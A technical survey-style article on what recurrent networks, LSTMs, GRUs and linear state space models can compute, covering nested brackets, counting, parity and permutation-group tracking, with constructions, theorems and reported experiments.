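Let 0 stand for a round bracket and 1 for a square one. The string `[ ( )` then takes two pushes and a pop:

| Symbol | Calculation | $s$ | $s$ in base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0 | 0 |
| `[` | 0/4 + 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.3 |
| `(` | (3/4)/4 + 1/4 | 7/16 | 0.13 |
| `)` | 4 × 7/16 − 1 | 3/4 | 0.3 |

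After the pop, the number is the same as it was after the first symbol, and the square bracket is back on top.

The network also has to read the top item. Siegelmann and Sontag's units use a function that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and turns anything lower into 0 and anything higher into 1. Applied to $4s-2$, this function gives 1 if the top item is 1 and 0 if it is 0. Applied to $4s$, it gives 0 only for an empty stack. Reading the top item this way works because the base-4 code puts every stack with a 0 on top below 1/2 and every stack with a 1 on top at 3/4 or above. Ordinary binary digits would not allow such a simple test, because a 0 followed by a long run of 1s is just below 1/2, while a single 1 is exactly 1/2.

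Two such stacks can serve as the two halves of a Turing machine's tape, and Siegelmann and Sontag calculate that 1,058 units are enough for a network to run any program. But their network reads the whole input before it starts to compute and then takes as many steps as it needs, whereas a network in a bracket test gets one step per symbol.

Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, built a stack that works at this pace. A push divides the number and a pop multiplies it, but a simple recurrent network applies the same weights at every step. They therefore used two units with the ReLU function, max(0, *x*), one to calculate the result of a push and the other the result of a pop. The current symbol adds a large negative number to the unwanted result, which ReLU then turns into 0. At the next step, both units read the sum of the two results, which equals the wanted one.

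Two units can follow any correctly nested string, but they cannot reject every faulty one. A lone `)` leaves both at 0, just as a complete string does. Korsky and Berwick add four units that detect a wrong closing bracket and record the error, so six units recognise Dyck-k for any k. They also state a result for all context-free languages, but it relies on relabelling the symbols so that the network's input includes the underlying brackets. Their proof does not cover a network that receives only the letters of $a^n b^n$ and $a^n b^{2n}$, without that bracket information.

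Each push adds one base-4 digit, which takes two bits. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for any 26 pushes. The 27th can force the computer to round, which corrupts the bottom of the stack, where the outermost bracket is stored. That bracket is the farthest from its partner. A 32-bit number has 24 significant bits, enough for 12 pushes, although *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) gives a figure of roughly 15. The limit is on nesting depth, not length. Each pop frees the digit its push used, so the same number could keep an outer square bracket through a million consecutive pairs of round brackets.

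### What remains at finite precision

Suppose now that the hidden state consists of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each, however long the input. It can then take at most

$$2^{pd}$$

different values. Korsky and Berwick derive from this that the network recognises a regular language. They define a finite automaton with one state for every possible value of the hidden state, and fill in its table by applying the network's update to each combination of state and symbol. The automaton then accepts exactly the same strings as the network. The argument works for any update rule, so gates make no difference. In the other direction, a ReLU network can imitate any finite automaton if it has one unit for each pair of state and symbol.

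More recent work starts from the same bound. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) uses it to compare the sizes of recurrent networks and transformers, and *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) examines which external tools would let a recurrent model recognize more than the regular languages.

No recurrent network with fixed precision can therefore recognise Dyck-2 without a depth limit, and more training cannot change this. But the bound still allows very deep nesting. Ten 32-bit numbers have $2^{320}$ possible values, enough to give a distinct value to every stack of two bracket types up to a depth of 319. The theorem will seldom explain why a network failed on tested strings. Explaining that requires knowing how many units a given depth needs.

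What a network recognises can depend on details of its arithmetic, such as rounding and overflow, as well as on the number of bits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the usual format for fractions, $1 + 2^{24}$ rounds to $2^{24}$. The sum of $1$, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$ is 0 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 1 if it adds the last two first. Nowak and colleagues show that one kind of linear recurrent network cannot compute parity in floating-point arithmetic but can do so with unsigned integers, which wrap around to 0 when they overflow.

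### Why an LSTM can count and a GRU cannot

A counter needs much less memory than a stack, and Weiss and colleagues showed that an LSTM can easily use one entry of its cell state as a counter. When the forget gate and input gate are both 1, the entry goes up by one if the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is 1 and down by one if it is −1. When both gates are 0, the entry returns to zero. While the network reads *aaabb*, the entry can run through 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The network can also detect a count of zero, because $\tanh(c_t)$ is zero only then. The weights do not have to be exact, because the gates and the candidate only need values at the ends of their ranges, which any sufficiently large positive or negative input will produce.

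A GRU has no equivalent counter, because its state stays between −1 and 1. To count to $n$, it has to fit $n+1$ different values into that range, so some neighbours will be no more than $2/n$ apart. If the values are spaced to fill the range when counting to 100, that spacing is too wide for counting to 1,000. The GRU also has to hold its gates at precise intermediate values. A simple network with tanh has the same problem, but with ReLU it can count by increasing one unit for every *a* and another for every *b*, then comparing the two. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) likewise treats LSTMs as more powerful than simple networks, but GRUs as in some ways no more powerful than simple ones.

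Weiss and colleagues describe the LSTM's counting as unbounded even at finite precision. Taken literally, this contradicts the bound of $2^{pd}$ states, which makes both the LSTM and the GRU finite automata. A 32-bit entry in the LSTM counts correctly only up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, after which adding 1 no longer changes it. The GRU has enough values to count that far too, since one of its entries can take about two billion different values between −1 and 1. The LSTM differs from the GRU in that it adds 1 in the same way whether the count is five or five million, so a network that has learned to count short strings already has the rule for long ones.

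A theorem can treat the counter as a true counter only if the precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Under this assumption, Merrill and colleagues prove that one nonlinear layer can solve a graph problem that the fastest kinds of parallel computation probably cannot.

Weiss and colleagues also trained both networks, with one layer and ten hidden units, on $a^n b^n$ up to $n = 100$ and on $a^n b^n c^n$ up to $n = 50$. Each test set had 1,000 strings, with $n$ up to about 200 for the first language and 150 for the second, and many of the strings were wrong by only a few letters. The LSTM classified 100% of the strings correctly for the first language and 98.6% for the second, while the GRU classified 87.0% and 86.9% correctly. In the LSTM, individual cell entries rose and fell with the count, although they drifted on longer strings. The GRU accepted strings with one *b* too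 many from $n = 39$ on, well inside its training range. It had more than enough values to count to 39, so this error was due to training rather than a limit on what the network could represent.

### A stack in a fixed number of slots

Counters cannot record the order of two types of bracket, and a stack encoded in one number needs more digits with every level of nesting. Hewitt and colleagues therefore asked what a network can do with fixed precision and limited nesting depth, as in Dyck-(k,m). This language is regular, so some network can handle it, but the standard constructions use more units than necessary. The most direct one has a unit for every pair of state and symbol, which requires on the order of $k^{m+1}$ units. For 100,000 types of bracket, about the size of a large vocabulary, and a depth of three, this comes to $10^{20}$ units.

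The best earlier construction, by Piotr Indyk, represents an automaton with $Q$ states using a number of units proportional to $\sqrt{Q}$, which is about $k^{m/2}$ for Dyck-(k,m). *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024) notes that some automata require this many. The square root is plausible because a network with $D$ units has $D^2$ recurrent weights, so $\sqrt{Q}$ units supply about $Q$ weights, one for each state of an arbitrary transition table. The table for Dyck-(k,m) is far from arbitrary, because a push does the same thing to every stack, whatever the stack contains. Hewitt and colleagues exploit this regularity.

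Hewitt and colleagues divide the hidden state into $m$ slots, each of which holds a code for one open bracket, or zeros if it is empty. In the simplest version, a slot has $k$ units, one per type of bracket, and exactly one of them is 1 when the slot is full. The construction requires units that reach exactly 0 and 1, which the logistic function never does in exact arithmetic. They assume that rounding makes the output exactly 1 when the input is above some threshold $\beta$ and exactly 0 when it is below $-\beta$.

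In the simple network, the first slot always holds the top of the stack. A push moves every code one slot down and writes the new bracket into the first slot, and a pop moves every code one slot up. As in Korsky and Berwick's construction, one fixed matrix of weights has to serve for both. The hidden state therefore has two halves of $mk$ units each, one for the result of a push and the other for the result of a pop, and at any time at least one half is entirely zero. At each step the matrix reads the sum of the two halves and sends a shifted copy to both. Let $u$, which is 0 or 1, be the value that a unit should copy. In the half that matches the current symbol, the weights and constants add up to

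$$\beta(2u-1),$$

which the logistic function turns back into $u$. In the other half, the current symbol subtracts a further $2\beta$. The total is then $\beta(2u-3)$, which is at most $-\beta$, so the unit becomes 0.

For two types of bracket and a depth limit of three, let 10 be the code for a round bracket and 01 the code for a square one. The string `( [ ] )` produces these states:

| Symbol | Half for pushes | Half for pops |
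|---|---|---|
| `(` | 10 00 00 | 00 00 00 |
| `[` | 01 10 00 | 00 00 00 |
| `]` | 00 00 00 | 10 00 00 |
| `)` | 00 00 00 | 00 00 00 |

The LSTM needs only one half, or $mk$ units instead of $2mk$, because it can leave the stack in place. Its first slot holds the bottom of the stack, and each new bracket goes into the next free slot. For a push, the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ contains the new bracket's code in every slot, but the input gate is open only at the first free slot, and the forget gate is 1 everywhere. For a pop, the forget gate is 0 at the top item, which erases it, and 1 at all slots below. The output gate passes only the top item to the hidden state $h_t$, and that item's position determines where the gates write or erase at the next step. The candidate does not depend on the previous state.

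A final layer of weights can compute the legal next symbols from either kind of state. An opening bracket is legal if slot $m$ is empty, a closing bracket is legal if it matches the top item, and the end of the string is legal if all slots are empty. Hewitt and colleagues count a network as generating the language if some threshold separates the probabilities of the legal next symbols from those of the illegal ones at every step. This is easier than recognition in one respect, because the network does not have to record mistakes. After `(`, the simple network pops its stack for `]` just as it does for `)`, but it still meets the definition because it had already given `]` a probability below the threshold. A recogniser would have to record the mistake, which would take something like Korsky and Berwick's four extra units.

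### Why the number of units grows only with m log k

A slot with one unit per type is still wasteful, since $k$ types need only $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ binary digits (rounded up). But plain binary codes make the top item hard to read. Suppose four types have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11. An output that detects 01 by adding up the units that should be 1 responds just as strongly to 11. Hewitt and colleagues solve this by storing each code followed by its opposite, so 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. The output for 01 now adds up the second and third units, which gives 2 for 0110 but only 1 for 1100. In general, the right code gives a sum of $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$, and every other code gives at least one less.

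With a few constant units that keep the thresholds simple, each slot takes $3\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - 1$ units. The LSTM therefore needs

$$m\,(3\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - 1)$$

units in total, and the simple network twice as many. Both grow in proportion to $m \log k$. For the vocabulary of 100,000 with a depth of three, the LSTM needs 150 units.

No other design can do much better. Since $m$ opening brackets can leave $k^m$ different stacks, the state needs at least $k^m$ different values, which means $2^{pd} \geq k^m$, or

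$$d \geq \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}.$$

The proof says nothing about how the network updates its state, so it holds for any recurrent method, however much it computes at each step. Since each unit in the construction effectively stores one bit, the fair comparison is with $p = 1$. For a depth limit of five, the figures are:

| Types of bracket | Minimum number of bits | Units in the LSTM construction | $k^{m/2}$, without constant factors |
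|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 8 | 15 | 40 | 181 |
| 32 | 25 | 70 | 5,793 |
| 128 | 35 | 100 | 185,364 |

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this efficiency helps explain why recurrent networks handle the syntax of natural language so well. Svete and colleagues object that the efficiency has little to do with nesting. They show that the same compression works for other memories of fixed size if the update is simple enough. One example is a memory of the last few symbols, which works like a stack that only pushes and drops its oldest item when full. With 128 types of bracket there are 256 different symbols, so remembering the last five takes 40 bits, hardly more than the 35 for a stack of five. A network would therefore save almost no memory by using the stack instead of this shortcut, which fails whenever a bracket's partner lies more than five symbols back.

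### What Hewitt and colleagues' networks learned

The researchers chose the construction's weights by hand. To see whether training would also succeed in networks of the same size, Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs on eight languages, which combined 2, 8, 32 or 128 types of bracket with a depth limit of three or five. Each LSTM had exactly as many units as the construction, from 6 for the easiest language to 100 for the hardest. They trained the networks to predict the next symbol, using training sets of 2,000 to 20 million symbols, and stopped after three consecutive passes through the data without improvement on held-out strings.

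The test strings were longer than any in training, with 85 to 168 symbols for a depth limit of three and 181 to 360 for a depth limit of five. The score covered only closing brackets, since a counter is enough to tell when a string may end or has reached the maximum depth. A prediction counted as correct if the network gave the right closing bracket more than 80% of the probability it gave to all closing brackets. Hewitt and colleagues calculated the share of correct predictions separately for each distance between a bracket and its partner, then averaged over the distances. Rare distances therefore counted as much as the very common distance of zero, and a network could not score well on short pairs alone.

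With 20 million training symbols, the error was below one in 10,000 for all eight languages. This is strong evidence that training can find weights that close brackets correctly over long distances, even with 128 bracket types, where most of the stacks in the test were new to the network. The depth limit was the same in training and test, so the experiment did not measure generalisation to greater depths. Each result is the median of three runs, so one of them could have failed without affecting it.

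The study doesn't show how the trained networks store the brackets. They had as many units as the construction, but a hundred 32-bit units can hold 3,200 bits, and the hardest language needs only about 35. A trained LSTM could spread each bracket over many units, or use values between 0 and 1, and score as well as a network that stores each bracket in its own slot.

### From existence to training

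These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training cannot easily reach them by small corrections from a random start. The weights push the units to exactly 0 or 1, where the slope of the logistic function, $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, is zero and no error signal gets through. In a trained network, the gates usually stop a little short of these values. A forget gate of 0.99 instead of 1 would leave only 37% of an entry after 100 symbols.

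Weiss and colleagues thought training was unlikely to produce a network that encodes a stack in a number, because the encoding depends on carefully arranged mathematics. But Bodén and Blair (2001) had already reported, in *Learning the dynamics of embedded clauses*, that networks can learn similar stack-like behaviour. Both can be right if a trained network only approximates the encoding, well enough for a few levels of nesting but not for many.

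Even if training found exactly the weights that Hewitt and colleagues describe, the network would not generalise to deeper nesting. With five slots, a sixth opening bracket pushes the outermost one out of the simple network's last slot, so the network would close the inner five brackets correctly and then treat the string as complete. The LSTM has no free slot for the sixth bracket. Extra units would not necessarily help, because a network trained only on strings nested at most five deep has no examples from which to learn to use a sixth slot. Weiss and colleagues make the same argument about counters that use several units, where training on a limited range gives the network no way to learn to use units it did not need within that range.

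## What more layers and linear updates change

All the constructions described so far use a single nonlinear layer. Networks used in practice usually stack several layers, and most recurrent layers in current large language models are linear. A linear layer cannot do everything a nonlinear one can, but adding a second restores some of the lost abilities.

### Tying the start of a sequence to its end

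Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2017), in *On the Long-Term Memory of Deep Recurrent Networks*, proposed a way to measure how strongly a network's output can tie the first half of its input to the second. Cut a sequence of $T$ symbols in the middle and write the output as a sum of products, each of which multiplies a function of the first half by a function of the second:

$$y(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{v=1}^{K} g_v(x_1,\dots,x_{T/2})\; g'_v(x_{T/2+1},\dots,x_T)$$

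The start-end separation rank is the smallest $K$ for which this works. With a finite alphabet, it is the rank of the matrix with a row for every possible first half, a column for every possible second half, and the output in each cell.

Suppose the output is 1 when the second half repeats the first and 0 otherwise. The table then has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its rank equals the number of possible first halves, $k^{T/2}$ for $k$ symbols. Parity, in contrast, has rank 1. If the output is 1 for an even number of 1s and −1 for an odd number, it equals the parity of the first half times the parity of the second. Levine and colleagues describe a function of rank 1 as one that models no interaction between the two halves, but the first symbol affects parity as much as the last does. The measure therefore reflects how much information about the first half has to be combined with the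 second, not how far a dependency reaches.

Their theorem concerns a special type of network, the recurrent arithmetic circuit, with the update

$$h_t = (W h_{t-1}) \odot (U f(x_t)).$$

Here $f$ turns each symbol into $M$ numbers. A simple recurrent network would add the two terms and apply tanh, whereas this one multiplies them entry by entry. Ziv (2019), in *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks*, a thesis that extends the paper, gives the result for $R$ units per layer. For almost all choices of weights, the separation rank with one layer is

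$$\min\{R,\; M^{T/2}\},$$

and with two layers it is at least

$$\binom{\min\{M,R\} + T/2 - 1}{T/2}.$$

With $M = R = 10$ and sequences of 20 symbols, a one-layer network has rank 10 and a two-layer network has rank at least 92,378. At 40 symbols, the one-layer network still has rank 10, while the two-layer network has rank above ten million. A one-layer network of this type would need millions of units to compute the same function as the two-layer network at that length.

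One layer is limited because its update is linear in the old state. Once the second half of the input is fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the $R$ numbers in the state at the midpoint, which is a sum of $R$ products. With two layers, this argument no longer applies, because the second layer multiplies its state by the first layer's state.

The theorem does not apply to a single nonlinear layer either. In Dyck-2, each of the $2^{T/2}$ possible runs of $T/2$ opening brackets has exactly one correct second half, so the rank is at least $2^{T/2}$. But Korsky and Berwick's one-layer network recognises the language with six units, given unlimited precision. The theorem therefore concerns only a kind of linear recurrence, and it is no reason to think that an LSTM needs a second layer. For more than two layers, Levine and colleagues offer only a conjecture.

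Ziv also trained ordinary nonlinear networks with one, two and three layers, keeping the recurrent matrix orthogonal so that it neither shrank nor stretched the state. In a task that required copying a sequence after a delay, three layers did better than two, and two better than one, at every network size tested. In a task that required comparing the start of a sequence with its end, a three-layer network stayed above 99% accuracy up to 1,350 symbols, and a one-layer network only up to 270. The bound does not cover these networks, so the extra layers may have helped by making them easier to train.

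### Why diagonal updates lose the order of events

Many linear recurrent networks simplify the update further by making the matrix $A(x_t)$ diagonal. Each entry of the state then has its own multiplier and never mixes with the others:

$$h_t = \lambda(x_t) \odot h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

Mamba, a widely used state space model, works this way. The design is fast but has trouble with the order of symbols. If $b$ is zero, the updates commute, because reading symbol 1 and then symbol 2 multiplies the state by $\lambda(x_1)\lambda(x_2)$, and reading them in the opposite order multiplies it by the same number.

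In many state-tracking tasks, the order of the changes matters. Take three objects in the order ABC. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. Mathematicians call a set of changes a group if any two can be combined into another member of the set and every change can be undone. A group is Abelian if the order never matters. To track a group, a network must report, after every symbol, the combined effect of all the changes so far.

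Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* that, at finite precision, one diagonal layer can track a group at all lengths only if the group is Abelian, even when the multipliers are complex numbers. The term $b$ does not remove this limit, even though two updates in a row add $\lambda(x_2)b(x_1) + b(x_2)$ to the state, and this sum depends on the order of the inputs.

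The proof considers how a single entry of the state can change. Suppose that some input shrinks it. In a finite group, repeating any change often enough restores the original arrangement, as swapping the same two objects twice does. After hundreds of such pairs of swaps, the objects are back where they started, but the entry has lost whatever it held, so it cannot be used to track the arrangement. An entry that grows or drifts steadily in one direction is also useless, because it eventually leaves the range of numbers the computer can store.

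That leaves entries that rotate around a point in the complex plane. If two inputs rotate an entry around different points, the inputs can turn it around the first point and then back by the same angle around the second. This shifts the entry slightly, and repeating it pushes the entry out of range. All the rotations must therefore share one centre, so they commute.

### Permutations of three objects in two layers

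A second layer can use the state of the first to decide how to update its own. Shakerinava and colleagues show that a network of $k$ diagonal layers can track a group $G$ at finite precision if and only if $G$ has a subnormal series of length $k$ with Abelian factors. Such a series leads in $k$ steps from $G$ down to the trivial group, which contains only the change that leaves everything in place. Each step goes from a group $N$ to a normal subgroup $N'$. A normal subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such that performing any change from the larger group, then one from the smaller, and then undoing the first always amounts to a change in the smaller group. Each layer tracks one factor $N/N'$, which is what remains of $N$ when changes that differ only by a change in $N'$ are treated as the same.

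The six permutations of three objects, known as $S_3$, have a chain of length two. Three of them are rotations, which move every object zero, one or two places along, wrapping around at the end. The rotations commute, so they form an Abelian group. Ignoring rotations leaves only whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd, and these two parities also form an Abelian group.

So two layers are enough. Let $r$ move every object one place to the right and $s$ swap the first two objects. The first layer holds 1 or −1 and changes sign at every $s$. The second holds an angle, to which $r$ adds 120° if the first layer is at 1 and from which it subtracts 120° if the first layer is at −1. For the sequence $r, s, r$, the states are:

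| Input | Arrangement | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | ABC | 1 | 0° |
| $r$ | CAB | 1 | 120° |
| $s$ | ACB | −1 | 120° |
| $r$ | BAC | −1 | 0° |

The same inputs in the order $r, r, s$ produce CBA. The first layer again ends at −1, because its value doesn't depend on the order, but the second ends at 240° instead of 0°. Each of the six arrangements has its own pair of values. Both layers multiply only by numbers of absolute value 1, so the values don't fade or overflow.

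Tracking the order of four objects requires three layers, because the shortest suitable chain for their 24 permutations has length three. For five objects there is no suitable chain, so no number of diagonal layers is enough. This limit comes from the form of the update rather than the amount of memory, since the current order takes only seven bits, which a one-layer nonlinear network can hold easily.

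### How often training found the two-layer solution

Shakerinava and colleagues then trained networks on nine groups. Training sequences grew from two symbols to 60, and test sequences had up to 1,000. A network succeeded if it was still more than 90% accurate at 100 symbols or beyond. The researchers report the best of three random starts after searching over state sizes and learning rates. Two of the designs were versions of AUSSM, a diagonal network whose multipliers are complex numbers of absolute value 1. The theorem implies that two layers of either version can track eight of the nine groups.

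The simplified version failed on two of the eight groups and the full version on four, so training missed a solution in six of 16 cases. Both versions failed on $S_3$ and on the 12 even permutations of four objects, the only two of the eight groups that require a second layer. The full version's other two failures were on Abelian groups that it had tracked with one layer. Since each score is the best of several attempts, individual runs must have failed at least as often.

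A one-layer nonlinear network tracked $S_3$ and the even permutations of four objects on sequences of up to 1,000 symbols. Like every other network, it failed on the 60 even permutations of five objects, although no theorem rules out success for the nonlinear one.

The two-layer solution is not especially fragile. Training succeeded when AUSSM started close to weights worked out by hand for $S_3$, and the network remained accurate on sequences at least four times longer than those in training. Training did not find the solution from a random start.

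### Parity and negative eigenvalues

Parity is the simplest group task, with only one change, which undoes itself when repeated. A model can track it with a single number that starts at 1 and is multiplied by −1 for every 1 in the input. But in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) found that all the models they surveyed with input-dependent multipliers restricted those multipliers to zero or above. They prove that no such model can recognise parity at all lengths with finite precision, however many layers it has.

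An input of all 1s shows why. The right answer changes with every symbol, but a number that is repeatedly multiplied by the same non-negative factor, with the same amount added each time, cannot alternate. It either settles down or keeps moving in one direction. After normalisation, the layer's output approaches a constant, so the next layer receives nearly the same input at every step and has the same problem.

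Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues extended this to networks with non-diagonal matrices in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2025). As Shakerinava and colleagues summarise the result, a network with several linear layers can track parity only if at least one layer has a negative eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. For a diagonal matrix, the eigenvalues are the multipliers on the diagonal. DeltaNet multiplies its state by $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$, which scales the direction of the key $k_t$ by $1-\beta_t$ and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. In the standard version, $\beta_t$ stays between 0 and 1, so this factor is never negative. Allowing $\beta_t$ to go up to 2 lets the factor reach −1, which makes the update a reflection.

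Replacing each multiplier $a$ with $2a-1$ is an equally small fix for Mamba. In experiments by Shakerinava and colleagues, standard Mamba failed on all nine groups. The modified version tracked parity on sequences of up to 1,000 symbols, and with two layers it also learned a group that involves counting modulo 4, which one layer cannot represent.

Counting modulo 3 requires a rotation, which has complex eigenvalues. DeltaNet can produce one by combining two reflections, so a variant called DeltaProduct applies several DeltaNet updates per symbol. These updates can also permute a list. For example, with $\beta_t = 2$ and a key proportional to $(1,-1,0)$, a single update swaps the first two entries of a list of three. Rotating three objects takes two swaps, so two updates per symbol are enough for every permutation in $S_3$.

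### Nested brackets without a stack

The restriction to non-negative multipliers matters less for nested brackets. Sarrof and colleagues show that models with this restriction can handle exactly the star-free regular languages, those that never require counting modulo a number. Dyck-(k,m) is one of them, and two layers can process it with close to the minimum memory.

The first layer counts. It adds 1 for every opening bracket and subtracts 1 for every closing one, so it always holds the current nesting depth. Steady drift made an entry useless for tracking a group, but here it does no harm, because the depth of a legal string never leaves the range from 0 to $m$. The second layer has $m$ slots, one for each depth. When a bracket opens at depth $d$, slot $d$ is overwritten with its type, and all other slots keep their contents. For the string `( [ ( ) ] ( ) )`, the states are:

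| Symbol | Depth | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` | | | `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `(` | `[` | | `]` |
| `(` | 3 | `(` | `[` | `(` | `)` |
| `)` | 2 | `(` | `[` | `(` | `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | `[` | `(` | `)` |
| `(` | 2 | `(` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| `)` | 1 | `(` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| `)` | 0 | `(` | `(` | `(` | none |

The network never removes anything. After the last symbol, all three slots are still full, but the depth is zero, so none of them counts. At any other point, the only closing bracket allowed next is the one that matches the bracket in the slot for the current depth. This works because the bracket still open at depth $d$ is always the last one that opened at that depth.

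The LSTM that Hewitt and colleagues constructed needs only one layer because its gates can depend on its previous state. The gates of a linear layer depend only on its input, so a layer below has to supply the nesting depth.

This means that a perfect score on Dyck-(k,m) does not show that a network has learned to push and pop, and that a linear network may do well on nested brackets but fail on parity, even though parity takes only one bit of memory.

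### A hierarchy of linear and nonlinear recurrence

Merrill and colleagues rank recurrent networks by how much unlimited parallel hardware could speed up their computation. Suppose a circuit of simple logic gates reproduces what a network does with $n$ symbols. Many gates can work at the same time, but some have to wait for the results of others, so the circuit needs a number of successive rounds that extra hardware can't remove. Problems that need more rounds are harder to parallelise, and so must be any network that can solve them.

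| Type of network | A hard task it can represent | Rounds for $n$ symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation-diagonal linear networks | simulating any finite automaton | about $\log n$ |
| DeltaNet and RWKV-7 | multiplying a long series of matrices | slightly more than $\log n$ |
| Nonlinear, with about $\log n$ bits per number | following a path through a graph | about $\log^2 n$ |
| Nonlinear, with many more bits | any problem solvable in polynomial time | probably no such shortcut |

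Permutation-diagonal networks rearrange the entries of the state as well as scaling them, and RWKV-7 is a linear design similar to DeltaNet. The rows are ordered from least to most powerful, and Mamba and transformers would come before the first row. Most of the boundaries between rows depend on unproved conjectures in complexity theory. A network's place in the ranking doesn't guarantee that it can solve every easier problem, as Mamba's failure on parity shows. For inputs of 64,000 to a million symbols, $\log n$ is 16 to 20 and $\log^2 n$ is 256 to 400, so nonlinearity multiplies the number of rounds by 16 to 20.

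The graph task separates linear from nonlinear networks. The input gives a start node, then a list of one-way connections ordered by the node they leave from, and then a target. No node has more than one outgoing connection, so a reader only has to remember its current node. At each connection, it compares that node with the node the connection leaves from, and updates its memory only if they match. If the start is 1, the connections are 1→3, 2→4 and 3→5, and the target is 5, the reader moves from 1 to 3, ignores the connection from 2, moves to 5 and answers yes. A nonlinear layer can do this with three counters. In a linear layer, the matrix $A(x_t)$ depends only on the input, so it cannot depend on whether the input matches the node in memory.

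For a single linear layer, the proof of impossibility doesn't rely on a conjecture, and it uses the same kind of table as the separation rank. If the graph has no connections, the answer is yes only when the start is the target. A table with a row for each start and a column for each target then has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its rank grows with the number of nodes. But the size of the layer's state sets a fixed limit on the rank it can achieve.

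Merrill and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on 70,000 graphs with up to 100 nodes and tested them on graphs with up to 300. All the networks did well on graphs of the sizes seen in training. On larger graphs, the nonlinear network remained almost perfect, while DeltaNet, RWKV-7, Mamba and a transformer became much less accurate.

This agrees with the theory, but the graphs were easier than those in the theorem. Each consisted of two separate paths. The numbered nodes were divided into two sets, and each node was connected to the next one in its set. The task was to decide whether the first and last nodes lay on the same path. In such a graph, a node is connected to its immediate successor exactly when both are in the same set, so the answer is yes if an even number of these connections are missing. A network could therefore solve the task by checking each connection separately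 and tracking parity. Mamba and standard DeltaNet already fail at parity, so their failure here may have a much simpler cause than the one in the theorem.

The second experiment tested products of 3×3 matrices with entries of −1, 0 and 1. In one version, the networks had to output an entry of the running product modulo a prime after every matrix. DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the nonlinear network were nearly perfect at the training lengths of up to 100 matrices, and lost only a moderate amount of accuracy at lengths of up to 300. Mamba and the transformer did poorly at all lengths, as expected from the ranking. In the other version, the networks had to tell whether the top left entry of the full product was zero, and the same three did best.

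The constructions behind these predictions are very different from what a network would learn. Merrill and colleagues use four layers to multiply arbitrary matrices with DeltaNet's restricted updates. The lower three layers group the matrices into blocks of 78 and, for each block, look up a series of 694 permitted updates with the same product. The fourth layer applies those updates. The lookup depends on the last 1,404 symbols, so the table would be astronomically large. The trained networks had only two layers, so they must have used another method.

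### M²RNN and the permutation test

If nonlinear networks track states better, it is natural to ask why language models rarely use them. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, argue that the main reason is the size of their state, and not the nonlinearity. The hidden state of a GRU is a vector, whereas linear networks of similar size keep much larger matrices. M²RNN combines a matrix state with a nonlinear update:

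$$\begin{aligned}
Z_t &= \tanh(H_{t-1}W + k_t v_t^\top) \\
H_t &= f_t H_{t-1} + (1-f_t) Z_t
\end{aligned}$$

The key $k_t$, the value $v_t$ and the forget gate $f_t$ depend only on the input, so a computer can compute them for the whole sequence at once, but it still has to compute the state one step at a time.

Mishra and colleagues trained four networks to track $S_3$ on sequences of 128 symbols and tested them on up to 512. M²RNN and the GRU stayed at 99.5% or above throughout. Gated DeltaProduct, with two updates per symbol and eigenvalues down to −1, was nearly perfect up to 256 symbols and then declined, although it can represent the task. Gated DeltaNet, with the same range of eigenvalues, did not learn the task. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work by Grazzi's group in which Gated DeltaNet solved $S_3$, so the outcome may depend on the training or the inputs. If the inputs are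 all swaps, for example, one reflection per symbol is enough.

The GRU can succeed here and still fail at counting because $S_3$ requires only six distinct values, however long the sequence. A nonlinear update can also pull the state back towards the nearest of a few stable values after every step, while errors in a linear update can add up. If a layer rotated its state by 120.1° instead of 120°, 600 rotations in the same direction would put it 60° off, halfway between the right answer and a wrong one. This may be why DeltaProduct did well at twice the training length but not at four times.

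Mishra and colleagues trained language models with 410 million and seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The table gives results for the larger models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Retrieval is the average accuracy on six sets of questions about a preceding text. The hybrids have one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers.

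| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14.80 | 25.2% |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 37.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 | 42.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 41.8% |
| Transformer | 14.94 | 45.5% |
| Hybrid with M²RNN | 13.00 | 55.6% |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 13.51 | 51.4% |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 13.10 | 55.1% |

M²RNN closes most of the gap between the GRU and the linear networks. At the smaller scale, replacing a vector state of 1,360 numbers with a matrix state of 86,016 lowered perplexity from 26.95 to 22.97, with a forget gate in both models, which supports the argument about state size. But the gate also helped. Adding one to the model with the small state lowered perplexity from 33.45 to 26.95.

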